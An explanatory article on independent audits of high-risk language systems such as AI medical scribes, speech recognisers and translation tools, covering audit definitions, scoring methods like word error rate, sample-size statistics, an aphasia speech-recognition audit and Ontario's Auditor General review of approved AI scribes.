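# Third-party audits of high-risk language technologies and the publication of their test data and error logs

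## What is a third-party audit of a high-risk language system?

A third-party audit of a language system is a systematic assessment, against stated claims or standards, by a body that did not build the system and does not sell or use it. Language systems are programs that process speech or text by transcribing, translating, sorting or writing it. Hospitals, lawyers, employers and asylum authorities now use them for work in which a mistake can do serious harm, and the people affected can seldom find out how often mistakes happen.

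An AI medical scribe, for example, records a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. At the cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into *plantenzorg*, the Dutch word for plant care. Most clinicians would catch that, but a wrong drug that really exists is easier to miss. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in a set of simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded the combination dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin, replacing a prostate drug with a bladder drug.

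The experimenters could count such errors because they had a human-made record to compare with. They found that 46 of 2,160 entries were wrong, eight of them in the name of a drug. The cardiologists said their own scribe captured medication "sometimes pixel-perfect, sometimes plainly wrong", but gave no error rate. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study at a single medical group, relied on clinicians' own reports about randomly chosen notes. The paper says independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary and vary between products. A vendor that keeps the recordings and the clinicians' corrections could work out an error rate for its own product, but patients could not, nor could hospitals choosing between products.

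### Audits and auditors

ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far the auditee meets a set of criteria. The auditee is the company or public body under examination. The criteria may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own advertising. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) includes in its definition communicating the result to the people it concerns. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that the purpose of an audit is accountability, and that an audit has a specific target and explicit expectations and should inform some judgement that has consequences. A paper that studies fairness in the abstract is therefore not an audit.

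Under these definitions, an auditor can test the claim that a scribe records the prescribed drug correctly in 99 of 100 consultations, but cannot test the claim that it is safe for clinical use until somebody has decided which errors count and how many are too many. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, uses *verification* for confirming that a particular claim is true and *evaluation* for measuring a system's properties. An audit may involve both.

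ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) class an organisation's audit of itself as first-party, an audit by a customer or other interested party as second-party, and an audit by a certification body or regulator as third-party. For a scribe, the first party is the developer. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that a check by the product team itself is better called an evaluation, since an audit's weight comes from its independence. The second party is the hospital or clinic that uses the scribe, and its checks can be substantial. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe over two months. They reviewed 356 of the notes for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left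 uncorrected.

Several parties may examine the same product. When Ontario's purchasing agency chose AI scribes for the province's clinicians, the vendors signed declarations about their own security. Medical evaluators marked sample notes for the agency and found a wrong drug in notes from 12 of the 20 approved systems. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) then reviewed how the agency had made its choice. The vendors' declarations fell short of even a first-party audit because they were attestations, which are signed statements that stand in for evidence.

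Writers on auditing disagree about how to classify a consultant hired by the vendor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls such a consultant a second-party auditor and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Birhane and colleagues call the same consultant internal, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external". ISO counts certification audits as third-party, although the auditee commonly pays for them. Because the labels are inconsistent, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, focus on who selects the auditor, who pays, what access the auditor gets, and what happens to the findings. They cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a seller of hiring software, where the company's control over publication led to conflicting accounts of the result. A paid auditor can still be a third party, because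 payment does not make it the builder, seller or user of the system, but readers need to know the terms of the contract to judge whether the auditor is independent enough to believe.

Journalists, academics and charities who test a product uninvited are also hard to classify as auditors. Raji and colleagues credit outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, but note that this work is not conventionally counted as auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) likewise requires an auditor to have formal access to the system. Birhane and colleagues do count outside work, and found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 in the computing venues they searched. The broader definition seems better for language systems, because an outsider who names the product, states the criterion and shows the evidence has done what an auditor does.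 Poor access still limits what such an audit can conclude.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and certification

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions from 38 fields, and a language model's score is a percentage. Mökander and colleagues treat benchmarks as tools an auditor may use, and warn that a strong score on TruthfulQA does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field. A benchmark of drug names could be useful in an audit of a scribe, but it would not by itself establish which product the score describes, who ran the test, or whether the items resemble speech in a busy clinic.

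In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail, for example by mumbling a prescription over a crying child or having two people talk at once. If the scribe then writes down the wrong drug, the testers know the error can happen, but they can't tell how often it happens in ordinary use because they chose the inputs to be difficult.

Certification is a formal decision that a product or organisation meets a standard. It can rest on an audit, but Mökander and colleagues point out that it also needs a standard fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* treats audits as more like certification than most papers do, since it holds that an effective external audit must reach an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that others can act on. Under that requirement, an audit that reported wrong drugs in 3% of notes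 but set no threshold for passing would be incomplete, although a hospital could still find the figure useful.

### The organisation, the model and the application

Mökander and colleagues also divide audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit covers the organisation's procedures, incentives and quality management, and who answers for failures. A model audit tests the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular job, for instance for performance, robustness to unexpected input, leakage of training data and truthfulness. In an application audit, the auditor examines whether the finished product's purpose is lawful and fits what the model's developer intended, and how its outputs affect people over time. For a scribe, a governance auditor might ask who at the vendor has to act on a report that a note names the wrong drug. A model auditor might test the underlying language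 model on medical text, and an application auditor would compare finished notes with what the doctor and patient said.

The application matters most for harm to individuals. The note in a patient's record depends on the model, but also on a microphone, a speech recogniser, the vendor's instructions to the model, a note template and a clinician who may or may not read the draft. Any of these can introduce an error, and the clinician can also remove one, so a good result for the model alone is weak evidence that the note is accurate. Mökander and colleagues add that what counts as unjust discrimination depends on context and varies between jurisdictions, so an auditor can say little about it from the model alone. They conclude that harms such as stereotyping and unfair allocation of jobs or services are best assessed at the application level, where black-box access (seeing only the system's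 outputs) is often enough.

They do not think application audits are enough, however, because some faults, such as those in training data, are easier to deal with at the source. They would require governance and model audits for developers of large language models and use application audits more selectively. Brundage and colleagues argue that improving a widely used model benefits every product that relies on it, and that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it uses, but they still expect particular high-risk settings to need their own assessments. The argument for starting upstream is strongest where many products share one general model. It is much weaker for a dialect classifier that a single agency commissions for a single task, because the model and the application are then nearly the same thing. Even a thorough upstream audit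 does not measure how often the scribe in a particular clinic gets prescriptions wrong.

### Kinds of system and high-risk uses

The errors an auditor looks for depend on what the system does with language.

| Kind of system | What it does | A high-stakes use | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Turns speech into text | Transcribing a medical consultation | A similar-sounding word replaces the name of a drug |
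| Translation | Turns text or speech into another language | Translating an asylum applicant's statement | "I" becomes "we", and the account seems to contradict an earlier one |
| Dialect identification | Estimates a speaker's dialect or region | Checking an asylum applicant's stated origin | A speaker from a border area comes out as a native of the neighbouring country |
| Text classification | Assigns text to categories or ranks it | Screening job applications | A qualified applicant lands in the reject pile because of an unusual choice of words |
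| Text generation | Writes new text from a prompt or source | Answering a legal question | The answer cites a court decision that does not exist |

One product may combine several of these. A scribe usually joins a speech recogniser to a text generator, so an error in a note has at least two possible origins. "Plant care" for pantoprazole looks like a speech recognition error. The same cardiologists also caught a draft containing "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer care. That looks more like a hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the audio, document or source that the output should reflect. An auditor who sees only the finished notes can count both errors but cannot always tell which component caused each one.

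A use of a language system is high-risk when an error can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, legal status, work or education. The same speech recogniser is therefore fairly harmless when it captions a holiday video but high-risk when it takes down a prescription. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, similarly explain that healthcare, hiring, education, policing and welfare systems are high-risk because they affect health, careers, freedoms and access to schooling. Laws such as the EU's AI Act draw their own boundaries, which may not match the consequences of an error. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a report on findings by the patient body Healthwatch England, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device.

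### Error logs and three ways to check a result

An audit accumulates test recordings, correct answers, prompts, code, the system's outputs, the auditors' labels, and sometimes the model itself. Any of this material that someone could release is an artefact. Item-level results are among the most informative artefacts because they give the system's output and score for every test item rather than only an average.

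"Error log" has two meanings. An evaluation error log lists the test items that a system got wrong, with its output, the correct answer and the type of error. The simulated medication histories came with something close to one, in supplementary tables detailing the scribe's mistakes. An operational error log records failures found while a system is in real use. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a case that such a log might include, in which a patient who had agreed to AI transcription found an invented claim of drug use in a medical letter.

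An evaluation log covers a known number of test items, each with a known right answer, so a reader who has both the log and the test items can calculate an error rate. An operational log contains only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. A patient may notice that the scribe recorded mushrooms she never took, but she is less likely to notice a symptom it left out. A short operational log may therefore mean that the system is accurate, or that nobody is checking its output. However, operational logs reflect use with real accents and in real clinics, and they can include failures that no test designer thought of.

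Others can check an auditor's published result by recomputing the figure, rerunning the test or repeating the audit. Suppose an auditor played 500 recorded consultations to an AI scribe and found a wrong drug in 15 of the notes, an error rate of 3%.

Recomputing means recalculating the scores from the released outputs. A checker with the 500 notes, the correct drug lists and the scoring rule can confirm the 15 errors, or object that two of them were acceptable brand names and that the rate should be 2.6%. This takes little effort and needs no access to the scribe, but it doesn't show whether the notes are what the scribe produced. The Auditor General of Ontario raised this worry about vendors who generated their test notes offline and merely signed a statement that they had not edited them.

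A rerun puts the same 500 recordings through the system again. This would expose doctored notes if the checker can get the recordings and the same version of the scribe. Vendors update their products, and a text generator may word a note differently each time, so finding 14 or 17 errors in a rerun does not by itself discredit the original count of 15.

Neither method helps if the test was unrepresentative or the vendor had trained the scribe on the test recordings. Training on test items, known as contamination, inflates the score, and a rerun would reproduce the inflated score. Repeating the audit means doing a new one with new data, such as 500 consultations from other clinics. The error rate will vary by chance, so 20 errors in the new sample (4%) would be compatible with the first result, but 60 would not. If there were 60, the checker would have to find out whether the first audit was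 wrong or the new clinics were harder, and would need the artefacts of both audits to do so.

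## How is an independent audit carried out?

An independent auditor first decides which claim to test, defines the users and conditions it covers, draws a sample and establishes the correct answers. The auditor then records the system's version, runs it, scores the output, compares groups of users and estimates the uncertainty. The audited organization has a chance to correct factual mistakes before the report is published. A January 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlined in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, groups this work into three stages: setting objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The order matters because an auditor who picks the scoring rule after seeing the output can pick the one that gives the preferred answer, perhaps without noticing.

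In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited six commercial speech recognisers, from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI. They tested how well these services transcribe people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Many people with aphasia also have trouble writing and typing, so they rely on voice tools more than most people and have fewer alternatives when the tools fail. The researchers used the services as any customer could, without access to the models' internals.

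### The claim and the conditions

A testable claim about a speech recogniser might be that its error rate for adults with aphasia is at most two percentage points above the rate for other adults. This claim names the users, the measure and the threshold. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that third-party evaluators state in advance why they are testing, what exactly they are measuring and what they are leaving out. The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the experiments before starting work on the system. The choice of measure depends partly on the purpose of the test. An employer worried about missing good candidates needs to know how many a screening tool wrongly rejects, while one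 with too many interviews to hold cares more about how many unqualified people get through.

Auditors should test the product under conditions similar to those in which people will use it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that leaderboard scores for the model alone are often not enough. For speech, *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes a minimum audit in which auditors define the setting, language varieties, expected users and level of risk before selecting test material. Even a small pilot should report the number of speakers, utterances and minutes of audio, along with the devices and recording conditions.

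Mei and colleagues tested recorded interviews in English, in which adult native speakers retold stories and described pictures. The results therefore apply fairly directly to a recorded interview with a clinician, but they are weaker evidence about a phone call to a pharmacy or about someone with aphasia speaking a second language.

### The sample and the correct answers

Ideally, an auditor draws test items at random from real use, but this is seldom possible with medical or legal material. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which collects lessons from a testing pilot in Singapore, advises testers to assume that nobody has the right dataset ready. If the vendor supplies the items, it may choose easy ones.

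Mei and colleagues took their recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people with aphasia and a control group. They cut each interview into segments, each containing what the participant said between two turns by the interviewer. After filtering, they had 4,342 segments from 321 speakers with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 controls. Segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 27 words in 39 seconds, and those from controls averaged 100 words in 71 seconds. The researchers opted out of data collection by the services so that the vendors would not train on the test data. They could not rule out that a vendor had already trained on the archive, since others can also obtain it.

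The correct answers came from the archive's human transcripts, but some time stamps were wrong and some segments included the interviewer's voice. The team built four automatic checks for such mistakes and reviewed 3,425 segments by hand where the checks disagreed. When a speaker said the wrong word, the team used the word actually spoken as the correct answer if ordinary spelling could represent it. They dropped any segment containing a word that ordinary spelling could not represent. This probably made the test easier, especially for the speakers with aphasia, so the measured error rates may be lower than those these speakers encounter in practice.

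### Running the system

An audit result applies only to one version of a product on particular dates. Mei and colleagues collected all their transcripts in the first two weeks of October 2023. For each service, they processed both groups' speech on the same day so that an update could not affect only one group. By the time their paper came out in June 2026, Google had released two successors to the model they tested, so the figures are weak evidence of how good its current product is.

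Settings can matter as much as the version. With default settings, Microsoft's service had an error rate of 79% because it stopped transcribing at long pauses, which are common in aphasic speech. Google's default model had an error rate of 57% and often returned nothing. The researchers switched both services to better-suited models, which brought their error rates into line with those of the other services. That was fair to the vendors, but a clinic that keeps the defaults would get the worse results, so a report for clinics should give both figures.

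Even then, between 9 and 113 recordings per service produced no transcript. The team ran them again in November and counted those that still failed as 100% wrong. Leaving them out would have improved a service's score when it failed to transcribe difficult speakers, since more of the failures came from the aphasia group.

Auditing a text generator takes more runs and more records. The International Network tells evaluators to log every input and output, along with the model version, the company hosting it, the test code, the prompts and the settings. Models with the same name may have materially different capabilities on different hosts. Output can also vary between runs even when the randomness setting (temperature) is zero, so the guide recommends several trials per item. Evaluators who adjust prompts to improve performance should do so on items outside the final test set.

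A small experiment shows how much a test's design can affect its outcome. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a language model play a text adventure and declare whether its quest was complete. When the model could answer only "complete" or "unreachable", it gave one of those verdicts in 38 of 40 games. When it could also answer "incomplete", it gave one of the original two verdicts in only 7 of 40. Repeated runs of the same set-up gave unstable results on three of four game maps. The experiment tested one model in one invented world, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Still, auditors of a legal chatbot should record whether the test let it answer "I don't know".

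### Scoring a transcript

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (S + I + D) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with others, I the number it inserted, D the number it deleted, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. A rate of 0% means a perfect match. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

Suppose a speaker with aphasia says "h- he wanted to they were um ball they were having a ball", which is 13 words if the false start "h-" counts as one. The recogniser writes "he wanted to they were having a ball". It has deleted five words and has not replaced or inserted any, so the error rate is 5/13, or 38%. But auditors usually clean both texts before comparing them, and the score depends on what they remove.

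| The cleaning rule removes | Correct transcript after cleaning | Words | Deletions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | h- he wanted to they were um ball they were having a ball | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Fillers | h- he wanted to they were ball they were having a ball | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Fillers and false starts | he wanted to they were ball they were having a ball | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Fillers, false starts and repeated phrases | he wanted to they were having a ball | 8 | 0 | 0% |

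Mei and colleagues regard relying on a single rule for cleaning transcripts as one of three common pitfalls in speech audits, and they scored the same output from six services under five rules. On the aphasia recordings, Rev AI had the worst average error rate against uncleaned transcripts (78%) and Google had the best (32%). With only the fillers removed, Rev AI had the best rate (20%) and Google came second (23%). Once false starts were also removed, further cleaning changed the averages by at most about three points, though a few close rankings still changed. A vendor could therefore choose a cleaning rule that improves its ranking.

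To decide which rule to use for their main results, the researchers asked people with aphasia. All six who answered preferred the most heavily cleaned version because it came closest to what they had meant to say. Six people is a very small sample, and the preferred version depends on the use. A speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery, for example, may need every "um" and false start.

Another pitfall is relying on word error rate alone. If the correct text is "the metrics", both "metrics" and "the mets" score 50%, although only the first keeps the meaning. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, found that measures sensitive to meaning exposed biases against some speakers that word error rate missed. Counting whole words also works poorly for some languages. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* adds a tone error rate for tonal languages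 and has annotators mark lost honorifics and "corrections" of a speaker's dialect towards the prestige form.

Hallucinations are the most serious errors that an average can hide. In a long transcript, an invented sentence may add only a few points to the word error rate. To find hallucinations, Mei and colleagues used automatic scores to pick out 1,198 suspicious recordings, read the transcripts, and listened to the audio wherever the text looked invented. They confirmed hallucinations in 56 recordings, all transcribed by OpenAI's Whisper, and 53 of the 56 came from the aphasia group. Some of the invented text was in other languages, and some looked like YouTube captions. These recordings make up 0.9% of the total, which is a minimum because nobody read most of the transcripts. Spot checks of the other five services found no hallucinations.

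### Scoring translations

A text can have many correct translations, so an auditor cannot score a translation just by counting its differences from one correct version. Bilingual annotators can instead mark each error and record its type and severity, using a framework such as the widely used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The auditor then weights each error by severity, for example 1 point for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical, and adds up the points.

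Automatic similarity scores, the cheaper option, compare the output with a human reference translation. Older scores such as BLEU count shared words and phrases, and newer ones such as BERTScore also give credit for words with similar meanings.

Word-overlap scoring and annotator review can give very different results. Suppose the reference translation for a line in an asylum statement is "I left the village at night because the soldiers came". System A gives "We left the village at night because the soldiers came", and System B gives "I fled the village during the night because soldiers arrived". A matches nine of the ten reference words, and B matches only seven. An annotator would find no serious error in B, but might well mark the "we" in A as a critical error, because it could seem to contradict what the applicant said in an earlier interview.

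Choosing severity weights also requires judgement. If one system makes 40 minor errors, at one penalty point each, and another makes two critical errors, the first scores better when a critical error carries 25 points (40 against 50) and worse when it carries 10 (40 against 20). A report that gives the number of errors at each grade lets readers apply their own weights.

*How to use machine translation responsibly in government*, a FedScoop opinion piece by former US Department of Homeland Security AI engineer Abigail Haddad, recommends testing on an agency's own documents and having qualified people rate the results. She adds that different uses may need different criteria and cut-off scores, since a tool that handles routine letters well might fail on technical documents. Automatic scores can still help with thousands of pages, for instance by picking out passages for annotators to read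 first. Annotators should also read a random sample, because such a filter would easily have missed the "we" sentence.

### Scoring generated text

A medical note or a legal answer has no single correct wording, and often no reference text. The most direct way to check one is for experts to compare it with its source. For an AI scribe, two clinicians could listen to the consultation, mark each statement in the note as supported or unsupported, and list any important omissions. They should work separately first, so that the auditor can see how often they disagree.

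Expert time is expensive, and many evaluators now use a model judge, a language model that grades the output against written criteria. The AI Verify Foundation describes human experts as the usual gold standard but says that relying on them doesn't scale. It adds that less predictable scoring methods need more careful human checking. The International Network tells evaluators to check a judge against human labels on a representative sample. Studies cited by Bronder have found that the order and length of answers can affect a judge's grades, and that judges can grade their own text more favourably.

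When errors are rare, the rate of agreement with experts is a poor measure of a judge's quality. If experts find a serious error in 20 of 200 notes, a judge that approves every note will agree with them 90% of the time while catching no errors. A judge that catches 14 of the 20 bad notes and wrongly flags 10 of the 180 good ones is more useful, but it agrees with the experts on only 184 notes, or 92%.

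Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party flags a note. Here the experts flag 10% of notes and the judge 12%, so e is 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804. Kappa is about 0.59 for this judge and exactly 0 for the one that approves everything. Kappa doesn't show that the judge missed 6 of the 20 dangerous notes, which is the figure a hospital most needs, so an auditor should report the misses and the false alarms separately.

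Expert labels can also correct a judge's bias. If the same judge flagged 12% of 5,000 further notes, the auditor could subtract the two points by which it overcounted in the checked sample and estimate that 10% of notes contain a serious error. The guide mentions a technique of this kind, called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it would improve precision very little here because the judge is so unreliable. The margin of error would be about 4.0 points either way, compared with 4.2 from the 200 expert labels alone, and running the judge on more notes would barely reduce it further.

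### Comparing groups of users

An average can hide a group that the system serves badly. Mei and colleagues found that error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia on every service. They then repeated the comparison after pairing recordings from the two groups that were similar in the speaker's age, gender, ethnicity and education, the background noise and the number of words. Matching left 1,224 segments in each group.

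| Service | All recordings: aphasia | All recordings: control | Matched: aphasia | Matched: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 12% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Google | 13% | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| OpenAI | 14% | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Amazon | 16% | 8% | 12% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| AssemblyAI | 17% | 8% | 14% | 9% |

The paper calls the findings consistent across both samples. The differences remain statistically significant after matching, but the gap is much smaller, at 1 to 5 points, so part of the original gap reflects other differences between the groups. Matching also removed many of the people most affected. It kept only 10 of the 97 segments from speakers with global aphasia, the most severe type, compared with 497 of the 1,454 from speakers with anomic aphasia, a mild type. Aphasia itself makes people say less, so matching on word count favours those whose speech is least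 impaired. The matched figures help to isolate a cause, but the unmatched figures are a better guide to how badly a service treats people with aphasia as they actually speak.

The last pitfall the researchers describe is treating a broad group as if its members were all alike. When they split the aphasia group, the average error rate was 13% for people who speak fluently but with wrong words or sounds, and 21% for those who struggle to produce words, compared with 7% for controls. By type of aphasia, it ranged from 12% for anomic to 31% for global. Whisper was third best of the six services for anomic aphasia and the worst for global aphasia, so the best choice of product depends on the patient. But the ranking for global aphasia is based on only 12 speakers and might not hold in a larger sample.

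Splitting groups can also show that an apparent difference isn't real. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) re-examined a dataset of 593 speakers in which men seemed to have about twice the error rate of women. When they compared only men and women who matched on ethnicity, age, first language and social background, the difference disappeared. The higher error rate for Black speakers remained, and it explained why recognisers seemed to understand native English speakers less well than some non-native ones.

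Herron and colleagues also recommend calculating an error rate for each speaker and then averaging those rates. If one person says 900 words with 45 errors and another says 100 words with 30, the pooled rate is 7.5%, but the average of their individual rates is 17.5%. Mei and colleagues pooled the words in their main results. The speaker average is usually better suited to an audit of harm, because it describes the typical person rather than the typical word.

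They advise considering whether to exclude speakers with extreme error rates, because one very unusual voice can distort the average of a small group. This advice suits such audits less well, because in a hospital or an asylum interview, the person whom the system cannot understand at all is the one at risk. An auditor who removes outliers should therefore also publish the result with them included.

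### Sample size and uncertainty

The rarer an error is, the more items an audit needs to find it. If a scribe invents something in 1% of notes, the chance that n notes are all clean is 0.99^n, which falls just below 5% at n = 299. An auditor therefore needs about 300 notes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error.

When an auditor finds no errors in n items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A vendor who reports no hallucinations in 100 notes has shown only that the rate is probably below 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 notes with no hallucinations.

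The choice of speakers also affects what an audit finds. In the aphasia audit, Whisper's transcripts contained hallucinations for at least 1.2% of the segments from speakers with aphasia, but for only 3 of the 1,843 segments (about 0.16%) from speakers without it. At the lower rate, an auditor who tested 300 segments would have had about a 60% chance of finding no hallucinations.

These figures assume that the items are independent, but 300 recordings from ten people are not. A system that performs poorly on one of a person's recordings will probably perform poorly on the others. Mei and colleagues allowed for this in their regressions by clustering on the participant, which treats recordings from one person as related. The correction can be large. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, cites work in which standard errors more than tripled once the calculation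 accounted for repeated answers to the same question. It also warns that a two-point difference between models is often just noise, even on a few thousand items.

To compare groups of speakers, Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of people needed in each:

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is how much error rates vary between speakers (their standard deviation). The z values set the risk of a false alarm and the chance of detecting a real difference. With a 5% risk, an 80% chance, σ of 15 points and δ of 10 points, this gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10², or about 35 speakers per group. The paper calls the test one-sided, in which case 28 would be enough. Detecting a difference of five points takes four times as many people, about 140. Longer recordings of the same speakers help only up to a point, because they don't reduce the variation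 between people.

An estimate should come with a range. If a scribe names a wrong drug in 15 of 500 notes, the estimate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%. A claim that it records the drug correctly in 99% of notes would fail, while a claim of 96% would remain undecided. Word error rates have no equally simple formula, so auditors often use the bootstrap. In a typical example, *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) drew 1,000 new samples from its test clips, allowing the same clip to appear more than once, and calculated the error rate for each. The spread of the 1,000 results gave the interval. When each speaker contributes many clips, resampling speakers instead of clips is safer.

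Making many comparisons also increases the risk of false positives. Testing six services on five types of aphasia gives 30 comparisons with the control group, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant by chance. Mei and colleagues adjusted their main tests for this. An auditor who tries many groupings and reports only the striking results will mislead readers even if every calculation is right. This is a further reason to write the plan down first.

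### Corrections and the report

Before publication, an auditor normally shows the auditee a draft, or at least the findings and the evidence for them. The auditee may know that the test used a discontinued version, that a setting was wrong, or that a drug name marked as an error is an accepted brand name. Microsoft could reasonably have objected to a report that gave only the 79% error rate from its default settings. An auditor who accepts an objection should rerun or rescore every affected item, including those where the correction makes the product look worse.

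The auditee's review of the draft report should have a deadline and a narrow scope. The auditee can dispute facts, but the audit is no longer independent if the auditee can also choose which groups appear in the results or delay publication indefinitely. Printing the auditee's response beside the finding is a good way to handle any remaining disagreement. The report should also list each change made at the auditee's request, so that readers can tell corrected mistakes from softened conclusions.

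The audit report needs to state the claim and whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. It should give the product version, dates and settings, the source of the sample, the numbers of people and recordings, the cleaning or scoring rule, and the results for each group with their intervals. It should also list failed runs and excluded items, say who paid for the audit, and include the outputs behind the scores where the auditor can release them.

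An auditor can usefully also list the changes that would make the result stop applying and should trigger a new test, such as an updated model, another language or a different kind of clinic. In FedScoop, Haddad advises agencies to keep testing translation tools on new documents after adopting them, because documents and needs change.

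## What have audits of medical, legal and asylum systems found?

Independent testers have found serious errors in AI scribes, legal research tools and speech recognisers that were already on sale. The accuracy of the dialect software that Germany uses on asylum applicants is harder to judge, because the results of a 2024 external evaluation were still unpublished in June 2026. The testers' access varied widely. Ontario's auditors could read a purchasing agency's files, while the researchers who tested legal tools had to paste their questions into a web page one at a time.

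### Ontario's approved AI scribes

In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario, Shelley Spence, reported on how the province had chosen 20 AI scribes for its clinicians. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, had tested the scribes during the bidding. The auditors reviewed the bids, the evaluators' comments and the scores, and interviewed staff, but ran no tests of their own.

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors turned them into notes, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. All 20 approved scribes made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen left out key details about the patient's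 mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

Two notes per product are far too few to estimate an error rate. If one recording contained a drug name that is hard to hear, that word could account for all 12 wrong drugs. The test does show that errors of this kind were common across the market. It may also overstate the products' accuracy, because the vendors made their notes offline and could have run the recordings several times and sent in the best version.

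The mistakes cost the vendors little, because accuracy carried only 20 of the 530 points in the scoring.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average score of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, including several speakers | 47 | 43 |
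| Security audit reports and risk assessments | 30 | 10 |
| Business matters, including price and training | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 of 530 points for approval, and no single criterion had a minimum. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security controls could still have earned 437 points, or 407 if it also scored zero for audit reports and risk assessments. Presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, so a vendor with none of them would have needed full marks on everything else.

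Supply Ontario refused to raise the weights, saying that the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate. The mandatory stage, which came before the scoring, covered the quality of notes, but vendors passed it by attesting that they met the requirements, so it added no evidence of accuracy. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future and to ask vendors for the results of bias tests, and said it would consider live demonstrations.

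CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing* (2026) reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, defended the programme by saying that doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions and that the errors arose in testing, not in real use. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes him as saying that the tests belonged to the stage "where we're reviewing the various scribes". The tests were part of that review, but the vendors whose scribes made these errors passed it and could then sell to doctors.

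The argument that doctors will catch the errors is stronger, but the audit did not measure how many they catch. Doctors told Glauser, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, that scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the notes. OntarioMD had issued guidelines telling doctors to review them, but the approved scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had read a note.

Another objection is that the products tested were out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the Toronto consultant Will Falk calls them "2024-era scribes" and says that newer generations are better. *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's summary of a meeting at which Spence spoke, applies the findings to tools in use through summer 2025. On either date, the test is weak evidence of the error rate of a scribe on sale now. The criticism of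 the scoring still stands, because under the same rules the agency could have approved an inaccurate product in any year.

Spence's office published the scoring table, the number of products with each type of error and some examples. It did not match errors to named vendors, so a clinic choosing among the 20 products cannot tell which eight got the drugs right.

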